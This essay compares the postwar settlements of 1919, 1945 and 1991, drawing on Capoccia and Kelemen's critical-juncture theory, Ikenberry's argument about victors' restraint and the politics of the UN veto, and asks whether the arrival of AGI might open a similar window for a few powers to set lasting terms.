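# Postwar settlements and the world order after AGI: 1919, 1945 and 1991 compared

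## The settlements of 1919, 1945 and 1991 in outline

Relations among the great powers went through three large reorganisations in the twentieth century. The First World War ended in November 1918, and the peace conference that followed did most of its work in 1919. The Second World War ended in 1945, but the winners had begun planning the peace years earlier and went on building it until about 1951. The Cold War, the long armed rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and their allies, wound down between 1989 and 1992. The shorthand for this last reorganisation is 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up.

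A *settlement* consists of the treaties, institutions and understandings by which states fix the terms of their relations after a major conflict. It can be a single treaty, but more often it is several, signed over several years. The *order* is the set of rules and institutions, left in place by a settlement, that govern relations among states over a period. A *victor* is a state or coalition that ends a conflict with enough power to propose the terms. A victor may still fail to get them. The United States, for example, never joined the League of Nations, which its own president had championed in 1919. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) identifies 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as the years when leading states remade the international order, and adds that many observers see the end of the Cold War as the latest such moment.

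People who study artificial intelligence have also taken an interest in these cases. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Many expect advanced AI to lead eventually to an international agreement on its use. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short study by van der Merwe and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the founding of the United Nations to see how agreements on that scale come about. The wider question is whether the arrival of AGI would create a period comparable to the three above, in which a few governments, or perhaps a few companies, could set terms that everyone else lives under for decades.

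### 1919: the Paris conference and the League of Nations

The First World War set the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria) against the Allies, chiefly France, Britain, Italy and, until its revolution, Russia. The United States entered the war in April 1917 as an "Associated Power", so it was not bound by the territorial bargains the Allies had already made with one another. The Central Powers signed armistices in the autumn of 1918, starting with Bulgaria on 29 September and ending with Germany on 11 November. Germany had asked for a peace based on the Fourteen Points, which President Woodrow Wilson had put to Congress in January 1918. The final point was a proposal for a league of nations.

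The peace conference opened in Paris on 18 January 1919 and closed on 21 January 1920. Thirty-two countries took part, but the full conference met only nine times, according to *The Paris Peace Conference and its Consequences*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. The great powers made the decisions themselves, at first through a Council of Ten, with two men each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. From March the main business passed to a Council of Four, made up of Wilson, David Lloyd George of Britain, Georges Clemenceau of France and Vittorio Orlando of Italy.

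The Allies excluded Russia and the defeated states from the conference. They did not invite Russia because they refused to recognise its new Bolshevik government (Office of the Historian, US State Department, *The Paris Peace Conference and the Treaty of Versailles*). The German delegation received a finished draft of the treaty on 7 May 1919 and could reply only in writing, and the exchange changed very little (Brandt, 2021, *Versailles, Treaty of*). Germany signed on 28 June.

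Under the 440 articles of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany lost about an eighth of its territory and a tenth of its population, along with all its colonies. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men, banned it from having an air force, and provided for Allied troops to occupy the Rhineland, in western Germany, for up to fifteen years. In Article 231 Germany accepted responsibility for the loss and damage of the war, which gave the Allies a legal basis for reparations. The victors could not agree on a sum in Paris, so they left it to a commission, which set it at 132 billion gold marks in 1921. According to Brandt, Germany eventually paid about 20 billion.

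Versailles dealt only with Germany. The Allies made separate treaties with Austria (Saint-Germain, September 1919), Bulgaria (Neuilly, November 1919), Hungary (Trianon, June 1920) and the Ottoman Empire (Sèvres, August 1920). Sèvres collapsed, and the Allies had to negotiate a new treaty with Turkey. Both sides signed it at Lausanne on 24 July 1923, by which time the peacemaking, counted from the first armistice, had taken longer than the fighting.

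The settlement's chief institution was the League of Nations. Its founding document, the Covenant, made up the first 26 articles of the Versailles treaty, and the League came into being when the treaty took effect on 10 January 1920. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. A smaller Council consisted of the main Allied powers, which held permanent seats, and four other members chosen by the Assembly. Article 5 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* required every member present to agree to most decisions in either body. Members promised to respect one another's territory and independence (Article 10) and to cut off all trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant (Article 16). The Council could only recommend what each government should contribute to military action.

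The League also supervised the "mandates", former German and Ottoman territories each governed by one of the victors. Another part of the Versailles treaty created the International Labour Organization (ILO) to set standards for working hours and worker protection.

Forty-one states attended the League's first Assembly in November 1920, and 63 belonged at one time or another, according to UN Geneva, the United Nations office that keeps the League's archives. The United States never joined. The Senate's last vote on the treaty, on 19 March 1920, fell seven short of the number needed, and in August 1921 the United States signed a separate peace with Germany that left out the League. Germany joined in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. The annotated text in *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, from the Office of the Historian, also records that Japan and Germany gave notice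 of withdrawal in 1933 and Italy in 1937, and that Soviet membership ended in December 1939. The League kept a reduced staff through the Second World War. In April 1946, with the United Nations already in operation, 35 of the 46 remaining members met in Geneva and voted to dissolve the League.

### 1945: the United Nations, Bretton Woods and the alliances

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and Japan signed its surrender on 2 September. The main victors were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. China was the fourth of the wartime "Big Four", and France later joined the great powers. The Allies had written much of the settlement before the fighting stopped.

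The monetary part came first, when delegations from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, a resort in New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944 and agreed to set up two bodies. According to Federal Reserve History, an online history of the US central bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would watch over exchange rates and lend to countries that could not cover their payments abroad, and what is now the World Bank would finance reconstruction and development. Members would fix their exchange rates but could adjust them.

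The IMF's founding articles took effect on 27 December 1945 with 29 governments, and the Fund began operations in March 1947 (IMF, 1998). The Soviet Union had sent a delegation to Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreements. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold on 15 August 1971, and by March 1973 the major currencies had moved from fixed to floating exchange rates. The IMF and the World Bank continued to operate after the currency system they had been set up to serve ended.

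The Allies were planning a successor to the League at the same time. The Big Four declared in October 1943 that they wanted a general international organisation, and between August and October 1944 they agreed on its outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin took the plan further at Yalta in February 1945. Delegates of fifty nations then met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945, as the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* recounts. They signed the UN Charter on the closing day, about ten weeks before Japan's formal surrender, and it came into force on 24 October.

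The United Nations resembled the League in outline, with an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a secretariat, but its voting rules were different. Members must carry out the decisions of the Security Council but not the resolutions of the General Assembly. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France held permanent seats on the Council. In 1945 a Council decision needed seven votes out of eleven, and on non-procedural matters those seven had to include all five permanent members, which gave each of them a veto.

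The American, Soviet and British leaders met at Potsdam, outside Berlin, in July and August 1945, and together with France their countries occupied Germany in four zones. In February 1947 the Allies signed peace treaties with Italy, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland. They signed no peace treaty with Germany to match the Treaty of Versailles, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states, one in each camp of the Cold War.

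On trade, governments ended up with a narrower agreement than they had planned. More than fifty countries negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization, which would have covered employment, investment and commodity agreements as well as tariffs. Meanwhile, a group that grew to 23 negotiated tariff cuts, and on 30 October 1947 they signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), meant as a stopgap until the larger organisation existed. According to *The GATT years*, published by the World Trade Organization (WTO), the agreement contained 45,000 tariff concessions affecting about a fifth of world trade. In 1950 the US government announced that it would not ask Congress to ratify the larger charter. GATT remained officially provisional for 47 years in all, until the WTO replaced it on 1 January 1995.

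The alliances came last, after the wartime coalition had split. On 4 April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty, from which NATO grew. Its members agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though each would decide what help to send. According to NATO's *Founding treaty*, the primary aim was mutual assistance against the risk that Soviet control would spread further across Europe. In September 1951 most of the Allies made peace with Japan, again in San Francisco, and on the same day the United States and Japan signed a security treaty that allowed American forces to stay. The United States also signed pacts with the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand in the same few weeks.

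The 1945 settlement therefore had two layers. The United Nations included the Soviet Union and gave it a veto. The monetary bodies, the trade rules and the American alliances took shape mostly without the Soviet Union. Ikenberry is referring to this second, Western layer when he asks why the 1945 order lasted.

### 1989–92: German unification and the end of the Soviet Union

During 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power one after another, and on 9 November East Germany opened the Berlin Wall. The two German states and the four occupying powers of 1945 negotiated Germany's future in the "Two Plus Four" talks. The six signed a treaty in Moscow on 12 September 1990. The four powers gave up their remaining rights in Germany. The Germans confirmed their existing borders, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and accepted a ceiling of 370,000 on their armed forces.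 A united Germany could choose its own alliances.

On 3 October 1990 East Germany joined the Federal Republic, and so entered NATO and the European Community without a new founding treaty for either. The Moscow agreement, formally the Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany, provided the peace settlement with Germany that the victors of the Second World War had not concluded in the previous 45 years.

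The Soviet Union itself collapsed within the next fifteen months. The Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the states of Eastern Europe, dissolved on 1 July 1991. In August senior officials tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and founded a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States, which eight more republics joined on 21 December. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, and Russia took over the Soviet seat on the Security Council.

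Few of the institutions were new. The United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, GATT and NATO carried on, and the states that emerged from the Soviet bloc applied to join existing bodies. The Soviet Union had signed a technical assistance agreement with the IMF in October 1991, while it waited for full membership. By May 1992 the Fund had approved membership for many of the successor states, and in August it approved a first loan to Russia. NATO later admitted former Warsaw Pact members under its 1949 treaty. The largest new structure of these years, the European Union, grew out of the existing European Community. Twelve states agreed to create it at Maastricht in February 1992.

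The 1991 settlement differs from the other two because the United States and the Soviet Union had fought through allies and clients but never in a general war against each other. There was therefore no armistice and no occupation of a defeated country. There was no single peace conference either. The closest equivalent was a summit in Paris in November 1990, where 34 states signed a charter declaring the division of Europe over, but the Soviet Union still existed and its dissolution was not on the agenda.

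The parties also disagree about who won. President George H. W. Bush told Congress in January 1992 that America had won the Cold War. Gorbachev rejected that account and held that the two sides had ended it together, by negotiation. The Soviet Union signed the German treaty as one of the four victors of 1945, so in law it was not a defeated enemy. Ikenberry treats these years mainly as a test of the 1945 order and does not list them as a separate settlement.

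The table dates each institution from the year its founding agreement took effect, except for the ILO, which began work in 1919, before the Versailles treaty was in force.

| Settlement | Key dates | Leading states | Main institutions and how long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Paris conference, January 1919 to January 1920; last treaty, July 1923 | United States, Britain, France, Italy | League of Nations, 1920–46; ILO, 1919 to the present |
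| 1945 | Bretton Woods, July 1944; UN Charter, June 1945; US–Japan treaty, September 1951 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, with China and France; the United States above all in the Western layer | UN, IMF and World Bank, 1945 to the present (fixed exchange rates ended 1971–73); GATT, 1948–94, then the WTO; NATO, 1949 to the present; US–Japan security treaty, 1952–60, then a revised treaty still in force |
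| 1991 | Berlin Wall opens, November 1989; German unification, October 1990; Soviet dissolution, December 1991 | United States, Soviet Union (then Russia), West Germany, with Britain and France | The institutions of 1945, retained; Commonwealth of Independent States, 1991 to the present; European Union, 1993 to the present |

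## When a short period counts as a window

A *window* is a short period in which the choices of a few actors are much more likely than usual to affect long-run outcomes. People who call 1919, 1945 and 1991 windows are claiming that governments could have signed something quite different in those years, and that the difference would have lasted for decades. This is harder to show than what the governments signed.

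Political scientists call such a period a critical juncture. The term belongs to a school of research holding that institutions change little for long stretches and can then change a great deal in a short time. Dozens of studies had used the term, often loosely, before Capoccia and Kelemen tried to tighten it in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). They define it as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

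This amounts to a choice test and a duration test. The choice test requires that decisions made during the period have a much better chance of affecting the outcome than decisions made before or after it. In ordinary times, economic interests, existing organisations and settled ideas leave leaders few realistic options, but in a juncture those pressures ease. The duration test requires that the period be short compared with the process it starts. That process is path-dependent, meaning that early choices narrow later ones because they become harder to reverse.

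Under this definition, any number of people can make the choice, but in politics it is usually a few. The economist Brian Arthur explained path dependence by imagining an island where many small chance events lead drivers to keep to one side of the road. But Capoccia and Kelemen point out that much of Europe keeps right because Paris adopted that rule in 1794 and Napoleon's conquests spread it.

A period can be a window for changing one institution but not another, so asking whether 1991 was a window is useful only if the question names the institution. The years 1989 to 1991 may well have been a window for Germany's alliances and for the Soviet republics. The International Monetary Fund, however, kept its role through those years and had new countries applying to join.

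### The duration test in numbers

Capoccia and Kelemen combine the two tests in a formula for how critical a juncture was:

score = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability at the end. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highly just because they are old. The probability part of the formula comes to 0.33 if decisions taken years ahead raise the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, but only 0.05 if decisions taken hours ahead raise it from 0.9 to 0.95.

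Nobody can measure such probabilities for the League of Nations, and Capoccia and Kelemen do not want historians to try. They offer the formula as a way to see what rival accounts disagree about. But dates alone are enough for a rough estimate of the time part. For an institution with no single end point, the table uses how long it has lasted.

| Period | Length | Effect | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
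| January 1933, before Hitler became chancellor | 1 month | Nazi regime, 12 years | 144 | 5.0 |
| Paris conference, 1919–20 | 1 year | League of Nations up to the Second World War, about 20 years | 20 | 3.0 |
| Institution-building, 1944–49 | 5 years | UN Charter, about 80 years so far | 16 | 2.8 |
| Berlin Wall to Soviet dissolution, 1989–91 | 2.1 years | United Germany and the successor states, about 35 years so far | 17 | 2.8 |

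Capoccia and Kelemen's model example is Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933. They take it from the historian Henry Turner, who found that about a dozen men decided the outcome that month and that a military government was still possible.

All three settlements pass comfortably. The League does slightly better than the Charter, even though it failed within twenty years of being created in one. The ratio is therefore not a measure of success.

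The ratio also depends heavily on the dates chosen. The five years from 1944 to 1949 include Bretton Woods, the Charter and NATO. Counting only the Charter, which took ten months from the Dumbarton Oaks talks to the signing in San Francisco, raises the ratio above 90. If the 1919 settlement was unfinished until the Lausanne treaty of July 1923, its window lasted four and a half years and the next war began sixteen years later, so the ratio drops below 4. Length also matters for the choice test, because a longer period gives the usual constraints more time to return.

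### Turning points, hegemonic wars and gradual change

A window, or critical juncture, is a period when people's choices could have changed what followed, even if nothing changed in the end. Some writers also call this a "turning point", but that term is better kept for a moment when events did change direction, whether or not anybody chose the change.

Capoccia and Kelemen similarly distinguish windows from tipping points, where a cause that has been building for years crosses a threshold. The end of the Soviet Union could be either. It was a tipping point if decades of decay had made collapse very likely whatever anyone did in 1991, and a window if Gorbachev, or the officials who tried to overthrow him that August, could have changed the country's course. Even if the collapse was unavoidable, many different peace terms could still have been possible.

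A window is the time in which leaders decide what to do with the power they have won. A hegemonic war, which decides which state will lead the others, can open one, but the window of 1989–91 opened without a general war. The idea of hegemonic war is central to the work of the political scientist Robert Gilpin, from whom Ikenberry takes the term "systemic change" for moments when newly powerful states remake the rules to suit themselves.

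Gilpin's view also challenges the whole idea of a window. If the strongest state's interests always determined the rules it wrote, anyone who knew the distribution of power could predict the settlement, and the choices of particular leaders would matter very little. Ikenberry thinks a newly dominant state has a real choice about how to use its position, and the choice test is valid only if something like this is true.

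Gradual change is harder to separate from a window because it also has dramatic dates. Capoccia and Kelemen compare two episodes in the growth of European Union law. The first was in the 1950s, when the negotiators of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, included an article that let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments did not foresee its effects. The article brought the Court a steady flow of cases for decades. The second was in 1963 and 1964, when the Court ruled that European law gave individuals rights they could rely on in national courts, and that it overrode national law.

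The rulings were landmarks, but Capoccia and Kelemen call only the treaty article a critical juncture. The Court always had a motive to extend its authority and cases in which to do it. If it had held back in 1963, it might well have made the same ruling a few years later. Its doctrines also took until 1979 to win acceptance across the Community. So one good way to test any supposed window is to ask whether the same people would soon have had another chance to do the same thing.

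### Why near misses count

Under this definition, a period can count as a window even if nothing changes. If leaders could have changed an institution, seriously considered it and left it alone, their choice still decided the outcome. Capoccia (2016) calls this "near-missed institutional change" in *Critical Junctures*. Obvious candidates are American membership of the League, which the Senate narrowly turned down, and the abandoned International Trade Organization.

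Collier and Munck disagree in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, where they hold that a juncture is critical only if it leaves a legacy of change that would not have existed without it. Their rule is practical because every decision has earlier causes, and a visible legacy gives the researcher a reason to stop at one of them.

The disagreement matters most for 1991, when governments mostly kept the institutions they had. NATO's survival does not count as the result of a critical juncture under Collier and Munck's rule, but it might under Capoccia and Kelemen's, provided leaders seriously considered replacing the alliance. Ikenberry recalls that many observers expected the Western institutions to break down once the Cold War ended. This is some evidence that change was plausible, but it doesn't show what the people making the decisions thought.

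Capoccia and Kelemen's rule is safer for comparing settlements because it guards against selection bias. Ikenberry's five dates from 1648 to 1945 are all years in which leading states remade the international order. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been twelve openings over those centuries and that states remade the order in five of them. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that an opening always produces a new order, when the true rate was five in twelve, and could not tell which conditions made the difference. Capoccia avoided this problem in an earlier study of European democracies between the wars by including those that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed.

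The cases are not independent either. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that people in a later juncture may know how an earlier one turned out and act accordingly. The planners of 1945 had the League's failure constantly in mind. If 1945 went better than 1919, that may be partly because the planners learned from 1919, and we can learn little about the effects of power or exhaustion from that part of the difference.

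### How open was the veto?

*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* criticises writers on critical junctures for lacking a theory of causality, which makes it hard to know what they mean when they call an event critical. One remedy is to specify what could have happened instead. Capoccia and Kelemen favour options that the people involved had, considered and narrowly rejected. They also advise against tracing the consequences so far ahead that everything else would have changed as well.

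The veto in the UN Security Council is a good test case for this. Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider it the most significant part of the Charter, and they judge separately how easily things could have gone differently in whether it existed, who held it and how it was used. Their work is a rough note based on twenty hours of research, mainly on two books, and no specialist reviewed it, but they give reasons that readers can assess.

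They think some kind of great-power veto was close to inevitable. The Big Four already had one over the drafting, since they could block amendments from smaller countries. The US Congress insisted on a veto, and if the Americans had one, the Soviet Union had to have one too. Stalin demanded it at Yalta in any case. The planners also expected the UN to have serious military forces, so each great power had a strong reason to want control over their use. If any one of these reasons had been absent, the others would probably still have produced a veto.

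France's permanent seat looks much more like a matter of choice. The Big Four did not include France, and an American draft from the end of 1943 gave the veto to those four alone. The demand for a French seat came largely from Britain. Churchill apparently wanted another European power to balance American influence within the Western camp, and France needed persuading. The alternative is clear in this case because a council with only four permanent members, each with a veto, had been the plan.

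However, Britain's motive came from its weakness relative to the United States, so another British leader might have pressed for the same thing. A choice can also be open without mattering very much. A Council without France would still have had an American and a Soviet veto, and would probably have been just as deadlocked during the Cold War.

The broad use of the veto is an intermediate case. The Charter exempts "procedural" matters from the veto without defining them exactly, so much depended on the habits members formed in the first few years. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the United States and the Soviet Union were both using the veto on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years. That cannot be right about the United States, which cast its first veto in 1970; the early use was mainly Soviet.

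This makes the habit look less accidental. The Soviet Union was usually in the minority, so it had a lasting reason to read its veto broadly, and every Council meeting gave it a new chance to do so. The European Court was in a similar position because it had a steady supply of cases. A firm early agreement on what counted as procedural might have narrowed the veto, but van der Merwe and Hadshar themselves suspect that the Cold War made the broad reading fairly likely.

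Their argument about the veto's existence includes a mistaken claim, that Congress sank the League because it had no veto. Under the Covenant's unanimity rule, the United States, with a permanent seat on the Council, could have blocked most Council decisions. The main exception was in disputes, where the parties' votes did not count.

A better explanation, given elsewhere in the same note, is that Republicans objected that the League infringed American sovereignty and broke with the tradition of avoiding foreign entanglements. A veto would not have met that objection. For instance, the Covenant's trade sanctions bound every other member directly, without a Council vote that a member could veto.

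The mistake doesn't show that the veto was optional, because Congress wanted one in 1945, whatever its members believed about 1919. If anything, the Covenant makes the veto look more likely. Under the League's rules, every Council member, whether a great power or a small state, could block most decisions. The Charter took that power away from the small states, but it would have been a far bigger step for the great powers to give up their own.

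### The case for 1963

All this assumes that the 1945 settlement was made in the 1940s. Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* traces the making of the European settlement from 1945 to 1963. In his account, a fairly stable peace took shape in Europe only after the powers had dealt with the question of German power, especially German nuclear weapons.

Trachtenberg starts by asking why the Soviet Union and the Western powers spent the eighteen years after 1945 in and out of crisis if both could live with a divided Europe. By 1945 Soviet forces held the east and the Western powers held the west, and neither side was willing to fight to change that. Trachtenberg recounts in *History Teaches* that President Truman remarked at Potsdam that a "Slav Europe" would not be "so bad".

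Trachtenberg (2021), *My Story*, argues that the division would have been stable if each side had let the other act freely on its own side of the line. The one exception was western Germany's strength, which the Soviet Union could not ignore and might in some circumstances have risked war over. Trachtenberg therefore treats the Berlin Crisis of 1958–62 as the central episode of the Cold War.

According to *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), President Kennedy was prepared to recognise the Soviet Union's special position in Eastern Europe and to keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. In return, the Soviets would have to accept the status quo in Central Europe, especially in Berlin. When the offer became clear to them in mid-1961, they took it as a sign that the Americans feared war, and they held out for more.

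Other scholars doubt that there was a puzzle. In Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, a set of reviews of Trachtenberg's later essays, the political scientist Richard Betts asks why anyone should have expected either side to accept the division of Europe. Both had strong ideological reasons not to, and West Berlin, cut off inside the Soviet zone, was bound to cause trouble, as it did three times in the first fifteen years. But his criticism concerns why a stable peace came late, and nothing in it suggests that the German question was settled in 1945.

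If the years from 1945 to 1963 were a single window, it lasted eighteen years, and the stable division of Germany that resulted lasted another twenty-seven. The result therefore lasted 1.5 times as long as the window, compared with 16 times for the institutions of 1944–49. Capoccia and Kelemen were reluctant to call the European Court's sixteen years of doctrine-building a critical juncture, so they would be unlikely to apply the term to these eighteen years. Other researchers apply it more broadly. In their well-known study of Latin America, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier use junctures of nine to twenty-three years.

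One could instead count 1961 to 1963 as a separate window, which opened when Kennedy's terms became clear. At two years against twenty-seven, it easily passes the duration test. But no great war had just ended, and neither side was a victor dictating terms to the other.

Trachtenberg's dating doesn't change the dates of the Charter and the Bretton Woods agreements, since both were in force by the end of 1945 and outlasted the crises over Berlin. It does more to weaken the broader idea that winning a war gives the victors a few years to settle how states will deal with one another. The victors of 1945 used those years to build institutions, but they didn't settle the question that later brought them closest to fighting each other in Europe.

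## Concentrated power and why a victor might limit itself

A great war often leaves one state much stronger than the rest just when the old rules have stopped working. After both world wars, the United States proposed institutions that would restrict its own freedom of action as well as everyone else's, though one would expect the winner to use its strength to take what it wants. The best-known explanation for this restraint, in Ikenberry's *After Victory*, depends on the winner expecting to become weaker.

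### Ikenberry's argument

Ikenberry calls the power that a state gains by winning a war a "windfall". It takes the form of a *power disparity*, a gap in military and economic resources between the leading state and the others. The winner then has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win repeated disputes over who gets what. It can abandon the other states and withdraw. Or it can institutionalise, giving up some of its freedom to build a lasting arrangement that the others will accept.

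The next premise is that the victor's lead will shrink as other countries recover. In Ikenberry's account, the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base" when the peace begins (the phrase appears in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller about his book). Rules that a state makes while it is strongest can keep benefiting it after its power fades.

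Weaker states have to agree to those rules, but they fear that the winner may dominate or abandon them. A promise does little to calm either fear because a strong state can break it. The winner therefore practises *strategic restraint*, accepting limits on its own power in return for the others' consent to a lasting arrangement. It does so through *binding institutions*, which are meant to make it harder for any member, including the strongest, to act alone. In an alliance with a joint command and permanent foreign bases, for example, the strong state can't easily leave and its allies get a regular say in what it does. Deudney and Ikenberry call this "co-binding" and see it as an alternative to balancing, in which states join forces against the strongest.

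How far a victor can limit itself through institutions depends on two variables. The first is the power disparity. A state with a very large lead can give up more now, and weaker states have more reason to want limits on it. The second is whether the states are democracies, because Ikenberry thinks institutions are harder to dismantle when democracies have joined them. He contrasts this with 1815, when a general security guarantee proposed after Napoleon's defeat came to nothing. He blames the failure mainly on the states' inability to make binding commitments, which was most visible in the personal and eccentric foreign policy of Tsar Alexander of Russia.

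The first variable can also work against restraint, because a state with a huge lead has less need of anyone's consent. The argument holds only because the state expects its lead to shrink. If it expected to stay on top indefinitely, it would have much less reason to limit itself.

### The bargain in numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration and do not come from Ikenberry. Suppose the states divide gains worth 100 in each of two periods, one just after the war and one a generation later. The leading state is strong enough to take 50 in the first period but only 20 in the second.

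| The leader's policy | Leader now | Leader later | Leader's total | Others' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominate in both periods | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Accept 40 in each period | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The leader gives up 10 now to gain 20 later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast the leader expects to decline. If it could still take more than 30 later, it would do better to dominate throughout.

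In the last column, the others lose 10 by accepting the bargain, so it isn't obvious why they should. Ikenberry recognises the problem and says that weaker states might prefer to wait for a better deal once the leader has declined. In the example, they would still accept if the war had left them so short of money that a gain later was worth less than half as much to them as the same gain now. They would also accept if the bargain increased the total by more than a twelfth, for instance through trade. Or they might fear something worse than an unequal division, such as facing another enemy alone.

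The others may also not keep their side of the bargain. In the later period they are strong enough to cut the leader's share back to 20. If there is an even chance that they will, the leader can expect 40 now and an average of 30 later, for a total of 70, the same as it would have had by dominating. Restraint is therefore the better choice in this example only if the institutions have a better than even chance of outlasting the leader's advantage in power.

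### How far ahead the United States was

The United States was the leading economic power at all three settlements, but its position was very different each time.

| | 1919 | 1945 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing | 32 per cent in 1913, 39 per cent in 1928 | About 50 per cent | 31.5 per cent in 1980 |
| Military position | Rapid demobilisation | Dominant outside the area the Red Army held | About 40 per cent of world military spending from 1993 |

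The manufacturing figure for 1945 is from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and the others are estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, whose series has no entry for 1919. Kennedy attributes America's half share in 1945 partly to the temporary weakness of other countries. The American share fell to 45 per cent by 1953 and kept falling as Europe and Japan recovered and as world manufacturing more than tripled between 1953 and 1973. CIA estimates show a similar decline in the American share of world output, from 26 per cent in 1960 to 21.5 per cent in 1980.

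Ikenberry's premise that the leader's power base will decline was therefore correct for 1945. But his theory holds only if American officials expected the decline, and the figures can't show whether they did.

Economic size also overstates what a state can do. In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), a sceptical review of *After Victory*, the historian J. M. Roberts complains that Ikenberry's power rankings leave out each country's commitments. In 1919 the United States demobilised so quickly that its military power had almost gone before discussion of the peace treaties had properly begun. In 1945 the Americans had no answer to the Red Army in Eastern Europe. The strategy of restraint also applied only to the Western part of the 1945 settlement, where the power disparity was greatest. In conflicts with the communist states, the United States relied on the traditional economic, political and military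 instruments, as the historian Alex Roland notes in his review of *After Victory*.

The American lead after 1991 was more military than industrial. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the United States accounted for around 40 per cent of world military spending from 1993 to 2017. In *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, Ikenberry (2001) writes that 80 per cent of the world's military research and development took place there. He also reports that the American economy grew by 26 per cent between 1990 and 1998, against 17 per cent for Europe and 7 per cent for Japan.

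Some of the American military lead came from choices that could not continue indefinitely. *Can US Afford Global Military Supremacy*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that other countries spent a smaller share of their income on defence in the 1990s and that the United States spent a larger share after the September 2001 attacks. Meanwhile, the rest of the world's economy was growing faster than America's.

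These figures only partly fit the theory. They support Ikenberry's view that the United States had far more to bargain with in 1945 than in 1919. But he also says that by the end of the century it led its nearest rival by a larger margin than any leading state in three hundred years. If a bigger gap means more institution-building, governments should have built more in the 1990s than in the 1940s. They did create the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization, but nothing on the scale of 1944 to 1951. Ikenberry can reply that the older institutions still worked, which is reasonable but makes the effect of power disparity harder to see.

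### The Senate and the League

The American refusal to join the League of Nations is the clearest case of abandonment in the three settlements. It fits the theory poorly, because the United States had the largest economy in the world, the main victors were democracies, and the Europeans wanted an American commitment. France dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for British and American promises to defend France. Wilson and Lloyd George signed treaties making these promises on the same day as the Treaty of Versailles. The Senate never voted on the American treaty, and the British one lapsed because it depended on the American one.

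The League came much closer to approval. Ratification needed two-thirds of the senators voting. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to attach reservations. The most important limited the territorial guarantee in Article 10, so that the United States had no duty to protect another member unless Congress accepted that duty in the particular case. Wilson thought this destroyed the point of the League and told Democrats to vote against the treaty with Lodge's reservations.

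On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39, and without them by 53 to 38. On 19 March 1920 a version with reservations won 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two-thirds it needed. Of the 35 who voted against, 23 were Democrats and 12 were Republicans who opposed the League on any terms. If seven of those Democrats had changed sides, the United States would have joined the League.

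Most senators voted for League membership on some terms, and only a small group wanted what Ikenberry means by abandonment. He attributes the failure to Wilson's stubborn convictions about law and institutions, a poor use of American power, and missed opportunities. He thinks an institutional bargain was within reach. The vote of March 1920 supports this, since the margin was small and Wilson's instructions probably decided it. But a theory becomes hard to test if it explains the successes by power and democracy and the failures by personality.

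The episode also complicates the second variable, because democracy can make a promise harder to give as well as harder to break. Roberts recalls that nineteenth-century European statesmen were often exasperated that British parliamentary governments could not commit their successors. Wilson had a worse problem in 1919, because he could not commit his own legislature.

Those two effects may have the same cause. A treaty that must win two-thirds of the Senate will need support from both parties, which should help it survive a change of government. Wilson took no senators to Paris. The American delegation to San Francisco in 1945 included leading senators from each party, and the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. It approved the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 by 82 to 13.

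### What the United States gave up after 1945

The years after 1945 provide Ikenberry's best evidence, although the limits on the United States were looser than the word "binding" suggests. He says that the United States tried to bind other countries while leaving itself as free as possible. Its veto let it block Security Council action against it, the North Atlantic Treaty let each ally decide what help to send, and the proposed International Trade Organization never reached a vote in Congress.

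But some limits did matter. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at 35 dollars an ounce, which let other governments put pressure on its monetary policy. Under GATT, if it lowered a tariff for one member, it usually had to lower it for all. For decades it also kept troops in Europe and Japan, where they would have been among the first casualties of an attack.

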